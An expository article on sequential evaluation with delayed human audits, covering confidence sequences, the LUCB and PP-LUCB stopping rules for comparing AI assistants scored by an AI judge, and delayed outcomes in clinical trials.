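# How late human audits delay stopping decisions in sequential evaluation

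## How sequential evaluation decides when to stop

In sequential evaluation, the evaluator compares alternatives by looking at results as they come in and deciding, after each look, whether to continue or to stop and name a winner. Its traditional uses are clinical trials and industrial quality control. Websites now use it to compare versions of a page, and AI developers use it to compare models. It saves money because a large difference shows up early, and the evaluator can then stop paying for further tests. However, the results worth trusting often arrive late. An automatic score may be ready in seconds while the human check on it takes days, and the decision to stop has to wait for the human check.

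The running example in this section is a company choosing between two automated customer-service assistants, A and B. Each alternative being compared is an *arm*, a term from slot machines, and each test conversation an arm handles is a *pull*. An AI judge, a language model instructed to grade transcripts, gives every conversation a *proxy score* between 0 and 1, which is immediate and cheap but may be biased. Some days later, staff read and grade some of the same conversations. Each human review is an *audit*, and the company treats its result, the *audited outcome*, as the one that counts. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this arrangement in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*. They use illustrative prices of one cent for an AI score and twenty cents for a human review, and note that a call-centre supervisor may get through a few dozen calls a day out of thousands.

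The company wants to know which assistant has the higher true mean, which is the average audited outcome over all the conversations of this kind that the assistant might face. The true means are written $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Suppose for now that staff audit every conversation the moment it ends, and record a 1 if the assistant solved the customer's problem and a 0 if it did not. The end of the section adds the delay back in.

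### Why repeated checking raises the error rate

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is a range around the sample mean, calculated by a method that captures the true mean in 95% of samples. The 95% applies to a single calculation at a sample size that the evaluator chose beforehand. A company with a live dashboard instead recalculates after every conversation and stops when A and B look different. If the two assistants are equally good, random variation can still make them look different at any of these checks, and the company stops the first time that happens. The gap might well have closed again if the test had continued.

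Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated how fast the error grows when investigators compare two equally good treatments again and again, each time with a test at the 5% level:

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With no limit on the number of tests, one is certain to show a difference that doesn't exist. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the running mean's largest deviations from the true mean reach about $\sqrt{2\log\log t}$ standard errors after $t$ observations. A standard error is the typical distance between a sample mean and the true mean. The number of standard errors grows extremely slowly but without limit, so the running mean will eventually fall outside a band fixed at 1.96 standard errors.

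AI leaderboards have the same problem. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and examined the ranking 200 times as results came in. Ordinary rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs.

Pocock's remedy was a stricter threshold at each look. For five looks, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0158, which brings the overall error back to 5%. He illustrated it with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, in which tumours responded in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The difference would have been significant in a single test at the end, but it missed the stricter threshold for the last of five looks, and Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive. His method requires investigators to fix the number of looks in advance, which a company cannot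 do if it checks after every conversation and has no idea how many conversations it will need.

### Intervals that hold at every moment

A *confidence sequence* removes the need to plan the looks. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967, and Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, worked out versions that need few assumptions about the data. It is a series of intervals $\mathrm{CI}_1, \mathrm{CI}_2, \ldots$, one after each observation, such that

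$$\mathbb{P}(\text{for all } t \ge 1:\ \theta \in \mathrm{CI}_t) \ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

An ordinary interval satisfies something weaker:

$$\text{for all } t \ge 1:\quad \mathbb{P}(\theta \in \mathrm{CI}_t) \ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals and confidence sequences differ only in whether "for all $t$" stands outside or inside the probability. Suppose we run the same evaluation many times with $\alpha = 0.05$. With ordinary intervals, 5% of the runs may be wrong at the 50th conversation and a partly different 5% at the 51st, so the number of runs that are wrong at some point keeps rising. With a confidence sequence, at least 95% of the runs are never wrong at any point. The evaluator can therefore look as often as she likes and stop for any reason, including that the results look good.

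The price is width. For $t$ independent scores between 0 and 1, a formula from Howard and colleagues gives the half-width, the distance from the centre of the interval to its edge, as

$$h(t) = 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t) + 0.72\log(10.4/\alpha)}{t}} .$$

(Their published constant is 1.7, for a more variable kind of observation, and can be halved for scores between 0 and 1.) The numerator barely changes as $t$ grows, so the half-width shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, just as an ordinary interval's does, and four times as many conversations cut it about in half. Howard and colleagues found that with a well-chosen sequence the intervals stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes, which seems a small increase given that evaluators can check the results as often as they like.

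### The leader and the challenger

Write $L_k(t)$ and $U_k(t)$ for the lower and upper ends of arm $k$'s interval at time $t$. The *leader* is the arm with the highest estimate so far. The *challenger* is whichever other arm has the highest upper bound. The evaluation stops, and announces the leader as the winner, as soon as

$$L_{\text{leader}}(t) > U_{\text{challenger}}(t).$$

This rule comes from LUCB, an algorithm named for its lower and upper confidence bounds. Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues designed it in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* (2012) for the more general task of picking the best several arms. Between looks, LUCB pulls the leader and the challenger because those arms are most likely to cause a mistake.

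With two assistants, the challenger is whichever one is not leading, but with three or more it need not be the one in second place. Suppose a third assistant, C, has handled only 20 conversations and solved 60% of them. Its half-width is about 0.46, so its upper bound is above 1 and C could still be the best of the three. *Learning from Local Walks on Dynamic Graphs with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives this as the reason for testing the leader against every rival's upper bound. Comparing the leader with only the runner-up could end the evaluation while a barely tested assistant might still be the best.

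The proof that a stop is correct takes two lines. Let $\delta$ be the chance of error that the company will tolerate, and choose the intervals so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all of them contain their true means at all times. Then whenever they do, a stop implies, for every other arm $j$,

$$\theta_{\text{leader}} \ \ge\ L_{\text{leader}}(t) \ >\ U_j(t) \ \ge\ \theta_j ,$$

$$\text{and so}\quad \mathbb{P}(\text{the rule announces a wrong winner}) \ \le\ \mathbb{P}(\text{some interval misses at some time}) \ \le\ \delta .$$

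The argument does not depend on how the evaluator chose which arm to pull, and Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove their version for any sampling strategy. To obtain intervals that all hold together, evaluators usually divide the error $\delta$ equally among the $K$ arms, so each gets $\alpha = \delta/K$.

The parameter $\delta$ bounds how often the procedure announces the wrong arm over many repetitions. A company that ran a thousand such evaluations with $\delta = 0.05$ should expect at most about fifty wrong announcements. $\delta$ is not the probability that a particular announcement, already made, is wrong, and it does not guarantee that the test will stop. If A and B are exactly equal, neither lower bound can pass the other's upper bound as long as the intervals hold, so the test never stops. LUCB avoids this with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It stops when the challenger's upper bound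 exceeds the leader's lower bound by less than $\varepsilon$, and the guarantee is then that the announced arm is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best.

### An example in numbers

Let the company set $\delta = 0.05$, which gives each of the two assistants $\alpha = 0.025$, and let it apply the stricter rule with no tolerance. Both assistants handle the same number of conversations. The formula for $h(t)$ then produces these intervals for some invented but plausible results:

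| Audited conversations per assistant | Half-width | A: mean and interval | B: mean and interval | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.208 | 0.77 (0.562 to 0.978) | 0.71 (0.502 to 0.918) | No |
| 400 | 0.106 | 0.81 (0.704 to 0.916) | 0.69 (0.584 to 0.796) | No |
| 1,600 | 0.054 | 0.80 (0.746 to 0.854) | 0.68 (0.626 to 0.734) | Yes |

At 400 conversations, A leads B by 0.12, but A's lower bound of 0.704 is still well below B's upper bound of 0.796. At 1,600, the lead is the same, but the intervals no longer overlap, with A's lower bound at 0.746 and B's upper bound at 0.734. Ordinary 95% intervals would already have separated at 400, with A's lower bound at about 0.772 and B's upper bound at about 0.735. A company using those would have picked the same assistant after a quarter of the conversations, but would have had no valid bound on how often stopping as soon as ordinary intervals separate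 leads to the wrong choice.

If the lead stays at 0.12, the rule stops once the half-width falls below 0.06, at about 1,290 conversations per assistant. A lead of 0.06 would take about 5,270, because the number of conversations needed grows roughly with one over the square of the lead. Requiring more certainty adds far fewer conversations. With the lead at 0.12, cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.01 moves the stop from about 1,290 conversations per assistant to about 1,520.

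These intervals are also somewhat wider than they need to be. An earlier version of the paper by Ao and colleagues tested a boundary of the same type on 1,000 simulated sequences. The target was 95%, but the intervals contained the true value at every moment in 98.8% of the sequences. A formula that gave narrower intervals while still meeting the target would shorten the wait before a stop.

### A requested audit is not an observed one

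With the audit delay restored, suppose that by one Friday each assistant has handled 1,300 conversations. The AI judge has scored all of them, and the company has requested an audit of every one. Staff audit the conversations in the order requested and have returned 400 outcomes for each assistant, with A ahead by 0.12. If all 1,300 outcomes were available and showed the same lead, the half-width would be 0.0597 and the evaluation would stop. With only 400, the half-width is 0.106, so the evaluation continues. The other 900 requests per assistant are *pending audits*, which the company has committed to paying for but which do not yet narrow the interval.

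A stopping rule must be what statisticians call *adapted*. Khosravi and Huo define a quantity as adapted if it can be computed at time $t$ from what has been observed by time $t$. Ao and colleagues state this condition for audits. If the evaluator requests an audit at time $s$ and it takes $D_s$ to come back, its outcome becomes available at time $s + D_s$, and no decision before then may depend on it.

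A confidence sequence allows freedom in when to stop, but not in which data go into the interval. Howard and colleagues show that the coverage holds even if someone chooses the stopping time with knowledge of the future. An interval computed from all 1,300 audited outcomes would have guaranteed coverage, but nobody can compute it on Friday because 900 of those outcomes are still missing. The company could fill the gaps with the AI judge's scores and get an interval just as narrow, but that interval would be centred on the true mean only if the judge is right on average, which is what the company ordered the audits to find out.

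## Why AI judge scores cannot replace returned audits

The AI judge's scores cannot replace audits, but an evaluator can combine the two. In January 2026, Ao, Chen and colleagues set out a procedure for this in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*. They called it PP-LUCB, for prediction-powered lower and upper confidence bound, because it adds AI predictions to the LUCB rule. In March they expanded the paper into *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, which they revised in November. All three versions correct the judge's scores in the same way, but each new version changed the intervals around the estimates. The description of PP-LUCB below assumes that every audit comes back as soon as the company requests it.

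### Splitting the true mean in two

Write $F$ for the proxy score of a conversation and $Y$ for its audited outcome, so that the residual is $Y-F$. For every arm $k$,

$$\theta_k \;=\; \mathbb{E}[F \mid k] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[Y-F \mid k].$$

The true mean is the mean proxy score plus the mean residual, because each residual is the true score minus the proxy score $F$. The judge scores every conversation, so the company soon knows the mean proxy score almost exactly, but it can learn the mean residual only from audits.

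Suppose that A's true mean is 0.80 and B's is 0.68, but the judge gives A 0.74 on average and B 0.79. The judge's scores put B ahead by 0.05, and another million of them would only confirm those two averages. The mean residuals, true mean minus judge mean, are +0.06 for A and −0.11 for B. Adding them to the judge's averages restores A's lead of 0.12.

An AI judge can rank two assistants wrongly when its bias differs between them. If it overrated both by the same amount, the ranking would still be correct. Ao and colleagues give examples of uneven bias. A judge may over-reward long answers in English and mark down short ones in other languages, which hurts whichever assistant is more concise. A judge of compliance systems may reward helpfulness even where the helpful answer breaks the rules.

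### Identical scores, different winners

Ao and colleagues prove that no procedure can do without audits if the bias may take any form. They describe two possible worlds. In both, the judge gives each assistant a 0 half the time and a 1 half the time, and the audited outcome depends on the score as follows:

| | Outcome when the score is 0 | Outcome when the score is 1 | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
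| World 1, assistant A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| World 1, assistant B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| World 2, assistant A | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| World 2, assistant B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A is better in World 1 and B is better in World 2, but the proxy scores have the same distribution in both. A procedure that sees only scores must therefore choose A with the same probability $p$ in both worlds. It errs with probability $1-p$ in World 1 and $p$ in World 2, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more. The proof holds for any number of scores, even if the procedure chooses which assistant to test and when to stop as it goes. A single audit would identify the world here, because after a score of 0, the outcome is 0.2 in one world and 0.0 in the other.

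The result concerns the worst case. If the company knew that the judge's bias differed by at most 0.02 between A and B, it could name a winner from a lead of 0.05 in the proxy means. Older methods for combining cheap and expensive tests often rely on a known limit like this. For a new assistant and a new judge, however, audits seem to be the only way to establish one.

Ao and colleagues also report a simulation in which choosing by proxy score alone was right in 0% of runs, but the design they describe does not explain that figure. It has four arms with true means of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Each audited outcome is 0 or 1, and the proxy score is that outcome plus a bias of 0.1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, cut off at 0 and 1. According to the January version, every arm had the same bias. The mean proxy scores are then about 0.72, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.46. That order is correct,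 so picking the arm with the highest average score would nearly always have been right.

In March, Ao and colleagues attributed the 0% to bias that differs between arms, but their description of the simulated arms again gives all four a bias of 0.1. They may have counted runs that never reached a decision as wrong, or used other biases in this test. The main text of the November revision omits the test. The argument for audits rests on the two-worlds proof, which does not depend on the simulation.

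### Auditing only the interesting cases

When a company can audit only some conversations, picking those with unusual scores is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but the average of the audited outcomes then no longer estimates the true mean. The November revision contains an example in which this selection leads to choosing the wrong arm.

Take two arms whose proxy scores both spread evenly between 0 and 1. Staff audit every conversation that scores above 0.5 and a random 10% of the rest. On arm 1, the audited outcome always equals the score, so the true mean is 0.5. On arm 2, the judge is badly wrong. Conversations that score 0.5 or less all turn out to deserve a 1, and those above 0.5 deserve one minus their score. Arm 2's true mean is 0.625, so it is the better arm. With unlimited data, the estimates settle at these values:

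| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Average of audited outcomes only | 0.705 | 0.318 |
| Mean proxy score plus weighted residuals | 0.500 | 0.625 |

The plain average puts arm 1 far ahead because staff rarely review the low-scoring conversations in which arm 2 does well. More audits under the same rule would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

The last row comes from dividing each residual by the probability that its case is audited. Of 1,000 conversations on arm 2, about 500 score low, and staff audit 50 of those. Their residuals average 0.75, and dividing by 0.1 makes each count ten times, for a total of 375. Staff audit all of the other 500. Their residuals average −0.5, and dividing by 1 leaves their total at −250. The sum is 125, or 0.125 per conversation, and adding the mean proxy score of 0.5 gives 0.625.

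Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. It works because a case with residual $R$ and audit probability $\pi$ contributes $R/\pi$ with probability $\pi$ and nothing otherwise, which averages out to $R$. The company has to record the probability for every case, and every kind of case needs some chance of an audit. If staff never audited low-scoring conversations, no weight could recover the missing outcomes. The choice of which cases to audit must also depend only on what the company knew beforehand, such as the score and the topic. If a reviewer skimmed the transcripts and skipped the ones that looked hopeless, the recorded probabilities would be wrong and the correction would fail.

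### How PP-LUCB works

Let $N_k$ be the number of pulls of arm $k$ so far, and $\bar F_k$ their average proxy score. The estimate of arm $k$'s true mean is

$$\hat\theta_k \;=\; \bar F_k \;+\; \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{s\ \text{audited}} \frac{Y_s-F_s}{\pi_s}.$$

The sum is over the pulls of arm $k$ sent to audit, and $\pi_s$ is the probability that pull $s$ is sent. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes it noisier. This way of combining many machine predictions with a few verified outcomes is called *prediction-powered inference*, after work that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. Ao and colleagues add intervals that remain valid when the evaluator decides during the evaluation which arms to pull, which cases to audit and when to stop.

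Like LUCB, PP-LUCB checks in each round whether to stop and, if not, pulls the leader and the challenger. It also adds an audit decision. After a case receives its proxy score, the evaluator sets and records an audit probability no lower than a fixed minimum $\pi_{\min}$, then audits the case with that probability. She may set higher probabilities where the judge is less reliable. In the November revision, PP-LUCB also pulls every arm in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so that no arm drops out of the test permanently. Ao and colleagues prove that, with this addition, the procedure stops with probability one if there is a single best arm. The chance of a wrong announcement is at most $\delta$, by the same two-line argument as for LUCB. The revision pairs PP-LUCB with another procedure, for evaluations in which one label scores several arms.

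### The two half-widths

Each arm's interval has a half-width made of two parts, one for uncertainty about the mean proxy score and one for uncertainty about the mean residual. In the March version both come from a boundary that Howard and colleagues published:

$$\psi(v;\alpha) = 1.7\sqrt{v\,\bigl[\,0.72\log(5.2/\alpha)+\log\log 2v\,\bigr]}\,,$$

$$w_F=\frac{\psi\!\left(N_k/4;\ \delta/2K\right)}{N_k},\qquad w_R=\frac{\psi\!\left(N_k/\pi_{\min}^2;\ \delta/2K\right)}{N_k}.$$

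Here $v$ is an upper limit on the variance accumulated over the pulls. A score between 0 and 1 can add at most 1/4 per pull. A weighted residual can lie between $-1/\pi_{\min}$ and $1/\pi_{\min}$, so it can add as much as $1/\pi_{\min}^2$ per pull, which is 100 when the minimum audit probability is 0.1.

With two arms, $\delta=0.10$, $\pi_{\min}=0.1$ and 10,000 pulls per arm, the formulas give these half-widths:

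| Boundary | Proxy part | Residual part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| March version, as printed | 0.021 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| March version, adjusted for two sides | 0.022 | 0.450 | 0.472 |
| November revision | 0.029 | 0.480 | 0.508 |

The middle row is there because the constant 5.2 applies only to a one-sided bound. A two-sided interval needs 10.4, the constant in the half-width $h(t)$ used earlier, so the March intervals appear slightly too narrow for their guarantee. The November revision has a new boundary with a two-sided proof.

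In every row, nearly all of the width comes from the residual. The company can stop only when the leader's estimate exceeds the challenger's by more than the sum of their half-widths. By the November boundary, that sum is about 1.02, even though the company has collected 20,000 scores and about 2,000 audits. Outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, so the true means cannot differ by that much.

These widths overstate the real uncertainty. Under the March formulas as printed, a lead of 0.12 would require about 600,000 pulls per assistant, and therefore at least 60,000 audits per assistant. If the company ignored the judge and audited every conversation, it would need only about 1,180 audits per assistant. The formulas require so many pulls because they allow for a weighted residual of up to 10 in either direction on every pull, although most of these residuals are exactly zero and the rest are usually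 far smaller than 10.

The January version had a narrower residual part, based on the squared residuals that staff had observed. If the judge is typically off by 0.25, that formula gives about 0.038 at 10,000 pulls, compared with 0.434 for the wider form. Ao and colleagues used the wider form in March and November, but they acknowledged in March that bounds that adapt to the observed variance could substantially reduce auditing.

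In one four-arm simulation in the November revision, PP-LUCB's intervals held in all 1,000 runs, but no run had stopped after 2,000 rounds. The March version reports much faster decisions. With four arms, a gap of 0.1 between the best two, and a 10% audit rate, the average cost was 1,552 units, or about 520 pulls at one unit per score and twenty per audit. Even if all those pulls had gone to the best two arms, the proxy part alone would have given each arm's interval a half-width of about 0.13, too wide to separate arms 0.1 apart. Those runs seem to have used narrower intervals than the printed ones, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of achieving the printed guarantee.

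Oddly, the printed residual part depends on the number of pulls and on $\pi_{\min}$, but not on how many audits staff have completed. If the company audited every conversation while leaving $\pi_{\min}$ at 0.1, the half-width would still be 0.434. If it spread 1,000 audits over 100,000 pulls instead of 10,000, it would have to lower $\pi_{\min}$ to 0.01, and the guaranteed interval would widen to a half-width of about 1.41 despite the extra scores.

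### The floor under the error

A simpler formula shows more clearly what additional scores and additional audits are worth. Suppose the company fixes both numbers in advance, scores $N$ conversations and audits a separate random sample of $n$. It estimates the mean proxy score from the $N$ scores and the mean residual from the $n$ audits. The two samples are independent, so the variances add:

$$\text{variance of the estimate} \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{var}(F)}{N} \;+\; \frac{\operatorname{var}(Y-F)}{n}.$$

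(If the audited conversations are among the $N$, there is a third term, twice the covariance of $F$ and $Y-F$ divided by $N$. It disappears as $N$ grows.) Let the proxy scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the residuals one of 0.25. The costs below use the prices of one cent per score and twenty cents per audit:

| Scores | Audits | Standard error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0267 | $30 |
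| 100,000 | 100 | 0.0250 | $1,020 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.0157 | $90 |

Spending another $990 on scores lowers the standard error by about 6%, while spending another $60 on audits lowers it by 41%. With 100 audits, the standard error cannot fall below $0.25/\sqrt{100}=0.025$, even with unlimited free scores.

The weighting in PP-LUCB has a similar but slightly higher floor. With a constant audit probability, the mean squared residual replaces the variance, so a judge that consistently scores cases 0.1 too high adds 0.01 to the 0.0625 in this example. Under the November revision, the evaluator can replace $F$ in the formula with a prediction fitted to earlier audits, such as a constant plus a multiple of $F$, as long as she fixes the prediction before deciding whether to audit the current case. The constant removes the consistent part of the bias, and a small multiple limits the harm from a judge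 whose scores are barely informative.

On Friday, the company has 1,300 scores and 400 returned audits per assistant, and the scores do help. If an assistant solves 80% of problems, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.4, so 400 audits alone give a standard error of 0.020. Adding the scores lowers it to about 0.015, which is what about 700 audits alone would give. All 1,300 audits would give 0.0111, but with only 400 returned, the scores can't lower the standard error below 0.0125.

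### When a good judge saves audits

The floor depends on how much the residual varies from case to case, and hardly at all on its average. If the judge were too generous by exactly 0.3 every time, the company would need only one audit per arm, since one residual would reveal all the others, but it would need many if the judge's errors were large and erratic, even if they averaged zero. With plentiful scores, the company needs $\operatorname{var}(Y-F)/\operatorname{var}(Y)$ times as many audits as it would without the judge. In the Friday example this is 0.0625/0.16, or 39%. If the scores were unrelated to the outcomes, the ratio would be 0.25/0.16, so adding them at full weight would raise the number of audits needed by more than half.

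Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy*, work out the savings when the evaluator chooses the best weight for the proxy. Their examples include prices tried out on real customers, where the costly observation is the customer's response and the proxy is a prediction from a language model. In the notation used here, they replace each outcome $Y$ with

$$Y-\beta\,(F-m),$$

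where $m$ is the arm's mean proxy score and $\beta$ is the weight. If $\rho$ is the correlation between outcome and score, the best weight leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the outcome's variance. The number of costly observations needed to find the best arm falls by the same factor, apart from constants and slowly growing terms. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the observations, and one of 0.9 saves about four fifths.

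Ma and colleagues subtract the proxy's own mean, so a constant bias, such as a score that is always 0.3 too high, does no harm. They assume that the evaluator knows this mean, $m$, exactly from running the proxy on a large set of cases before the test, and that every score during the test comes with a real outcome. In the variance formula, knowing the mean exactly is equivalent to having unlimited free scores, so $1-\rho^2$ describes the same floor. If the earlier cases differ from the live ones and $m$ is off by 0.05, the estimate is off by $\beta$ times 0.05, and collecting more outcomes does not shrink that error.

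The evaluator also has to learn the correlation during the test, from the same outcomes she is trying to use fewer of. Ma and colleagues warn that plugging in an estimate of the variance that the scores leave unexplained makes her overconfident and can lead her to commit to a decision before the data separate the arms. Their algorithm, PROBE, instead uses an upper bound on that variance, calculated from a regression of outcomes on scores. The bound relies on outcomes and scores following a normal distribution. In a replay of car-loan pricing data, PROBE needed up to 61% fewer observations to reach a decision than a method that ignored the proxy, and the reduction was larger where the correlation was stronger.

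Savings can also be very small. In the November revision, Ao and colleagues tested a related procedure on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people compared in pairs. Using the proxy to plan which labels to buy lowered the cost by 3.06%. A company with a new judge cannot tell in advance whether it will save closer to 3% or 61%. It has to estimate the spread of the residuals from audits, so it cannot work out how many audits it needs until some have come back.

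## Clinical trials with patients still awaiting their outcome

Medical statisticians dealt with late outcomes long before AI judges existed. Many clinical trials have planned *interim analyses*, where investigators review the results so far and may end the trial early. A *group sequential test*, like the one Pocock used for his lymphoma trial, sets the stopping thresholds for these analyses. Such tests usually assume that a patient's outcome is available as soon as treatment starts, but it can take weeks or years. So when a result crosses a threshold, some patients have been treated but have not yet reached their outcome date. Statisticians call them *pipeline patients*, and they correspond to pending audits.

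Pocock noticed this problem in 1978. If the lymphoma investigators had waited three months for each tumour to respond, the first analysis would have moved from January to April 1973, and more patients would have joined in between. He warned that these extra patients' results could contradict the decision to stop, but expected no serious problem unless the delay was unduly long.

### Sixty patients in the pipeline

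Suppose that investigators recruit 10 patients a month, up to a maximum of 240 over 24 months, and that each patient's outcome is available six months after treatment. The pipeline then contains $10\times 6=60$ patients at every look:

| Month | Outcomes available | Patients recruited | Patients in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 18 | 120 | 180 | 60 |
| 24 | 180 | 240 | 60 |

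With the delay, stopping after 60 outcomes spares 120 patients from joining the trial, compared with 180 if outcomes were immediate. Stopping after 180 outcomes spares nobody because recruitment has just finished. Faster recruitment reduces the number of patients spared. *A Bayesian adaptive design for biomarker trials with linked treatments* describes the extreme case, in which a trial with a six-month outcome recruits everyone within six months and so has no results to act on while patients are still joining. The investigators could pause recruitment at each look until the 60 outcomes arrive, but each pause would lengthen the trial by six months.

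Hampson and Jennison (2013), in *Group sequential tests for delayed responses*, worked out how to run a group sequential test when some enrolled patients' outcomes are not yet known. One of their examples is ASCLEPIOS, a stroke trial that measured outcomes 90 days after patients entered. At the first interim analysis, with 140 outcomes available, the monitoring board recommended closing recruitment. The investigators continued to treat and follow another 89 patients whose records were still incomplete.

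Late outcomes like these can change the result. Investigators usually compare two treatments with a statistic $Z$, the difference between the average outcomes divided by its standard error. In a hypothetical cholesterol trial that Hampson and Jennison describe, recruitment ends because $Z$ is 2.4 at the interim analysis, above the stopping threshold of 2.3. The pipeline outcomes then bring $Z$ down to 2.1. The investigators can't use a standard group sequential test to decide whether they can still claim that the treatment works, because the test has no threshold for data that arrive after recruitment ends.

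### Separate thresholds for recruitment and for the verdict

The design of Hampson and Jennison separates the decision to end recruitment from the decision about the treatment:

1. At each look, the investigators calculate $Z$ from the outcomes they have. If it lies between a lower threshold $l$ and an upper threshold $u$, they continue recruiting.
2. If $Z$ reaches either threshold, they end recruitment for good.
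3. They wait until every pipeline patient has reached the outcome date.
4. They recalculate the statistic from all the outcomes. If this new value, $\tilde Z$, is at least $c$, they declare the new treatment better, and otherwise they do not.

The critical value $c$ is a separate number, usually lower than $u$. The investigators must set it together with the recruitment thresholds to limit the chance of a false positive, which means declaring a treatment better when it has no benefit. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of that chance allotted to the first look. In one version of the design, $u$ is the value for which $P(Z\ge u)=\alpha_1$ if the treatments are equally good. The critical value $c$ is then the solution, again for equally good treatments, to

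$$P(Z\ge u,\ \tilde Z<c)\;=\;P(Z\le l,\ \tilde Z\ge c).$$

The left side is the chance that late outcomes undo a promising result, and the right side is the chance that they rescue a poor one. Schüürhuis, Wassmer and colleagues (2024), in *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses*, show in a few lines why this keeps the error at the intended level:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{false positive at this look}) &= P(Z\ge u,\ \tilde Z\ge c)+P(Z\le l,\ \tilde Z\ge c)\\
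&= P(Z\ge u,\ \tilde Z\ge c)+P(Z\ge u,\ \tilde Z<c)\\
&= P(Z\ge u)=\alpha_1 .
\end{aligned}$$

At the month 12 look, 60 outcomes are available and 60 are in the pipeline. Suppose the investigators allot a 1% chance of a false positive to this look, which gives $u=2.33$, and also end recruitment if $Z$ is 0 or less. The balance equation then gives a critical value of about 1.44. In 10,000 trials of a treatment with no effect, about 100 would reach 2.33 and 5,000 would have a $Z$ of 0 or less. The late outcomes would move about 28 of the 100 below 1.44 and about 28 of the 5,000 above it, so the investigators would still declare the treatment better in 100 trials, or 1%.

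The critical value of 1.44 is lower than the 1.96 required by a single test with a 2.5% chance of a false positive. It is safe here because nearly all the trials that stop with weak results stay below it, and the few that don't are already part of the 1%. Hampson and Jennison also found values below 1.96 in the early stages of one of their best designs. Because such values might be hard to accept in practice, they worked out a version with a minimum of 1.96, which needed almost the same number of patients on average.

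Each later look has its own share of the error, and the shares add up to the limit for the whole trial. Each set of outcomes contains the previous one, so the successive values of $Z$ follow a known joint normal distribution, and the investigators can calculate these probabilities with standard methods. They can also wait to set $c$ until the late outcomes are in, which helps if they don't know exactly how many to expect. But they must not reschedule a look because the results are close to a threshold.

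Some investigators may be uncomfortable concluding that a treatment is better after they stopped recruiting because of weak results. Schüürhuis and colleagues describe a later variant by Jennison and Hampson that does not allow that conclusion. They also show that the original design still limits false positives if investigators keep recruiting after $Z$ falls to the lower threshold.

### How often the late outcomes reverse the result

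Hampson and Jennison calculated how often late outcomes reverse the direction of the interim result in two-stage trials, which have one interim and one final analysis. The trials had a 2.5% chance of a false positive and a 90% chance of detecting the benefit the investigators were looking for. When outcomes were delayed by 30% of the recruitment time and the treatment had that benefit, late outcomes corrected a wrong interim result in 1.2% of trials and reversed a correct one in 0.5%. If the treatment had no benefit, they corrected a wrong interim result in 0.4% of trials and produced a false positive in 0.2%.

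Reversals are much more common when the interim result is borderline. If the treatment has no benefit and $Z$ lands exactly on the upper threshold, the same late outcomes reverse the result 54% of the time. If the benefit is real, they do so only 4% of the time. Waiting for these outcomes therefore helps correct false positives, with little risk of overturning a correct result.

Late outcomes seldom change the conclusion, so most pipeline patients make the trial larger without adding much to its chance of detecting a benefit. Hampson and Jennison give this as one reason why delay makes a trial less efficient. Frequent reversals would mean that the investigators were ending recruitment too soon.

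### Ignoring late outcomes, or adding them without a plan

The investigators could treat the interim result as final and ignore the patients still awaiting their outcome. This keeps the error rate at its planned level, but those patients are given an experimental treatment and their data are then not used. Schüürhuis and colleagues point out that this raises an ethical concern and may conflict with the European Medicines Agency's guidance to use all patient data.

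It also wastes information. Hampson and Jennison compared a standard test that ignores late outcomes with their own design. Both allowed up to three analyses, and the comparison counted every recruited patient, including those in the pipeline. The savings below are relative to a trial with a single analysis at the end, averaged over a range of possible treatment effects:

| Delay as a share of recruitment time | Patients saved if late outcomes are ignored | Patients saved by the design that plans for them |
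|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| 10% | 21.8% | 22.3% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 16.5% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 0.8% | 8.5% |

With a short delay the two are almost equal, but at 40% nearly all of the remaining saving depends on planning for the late outcomes. Part of the advantage comes from scheduling the looks to suit the delay. Schüürhuis and colleagues compared two-stage designs on several measures, including the chance of success and the number of patients, and found only limited gains over standard tests. They suggested choosing the design that is easier to run. The table supports that advice when the delay is short, but it also gives a good reason to plan for late outcomes when the delay is long.

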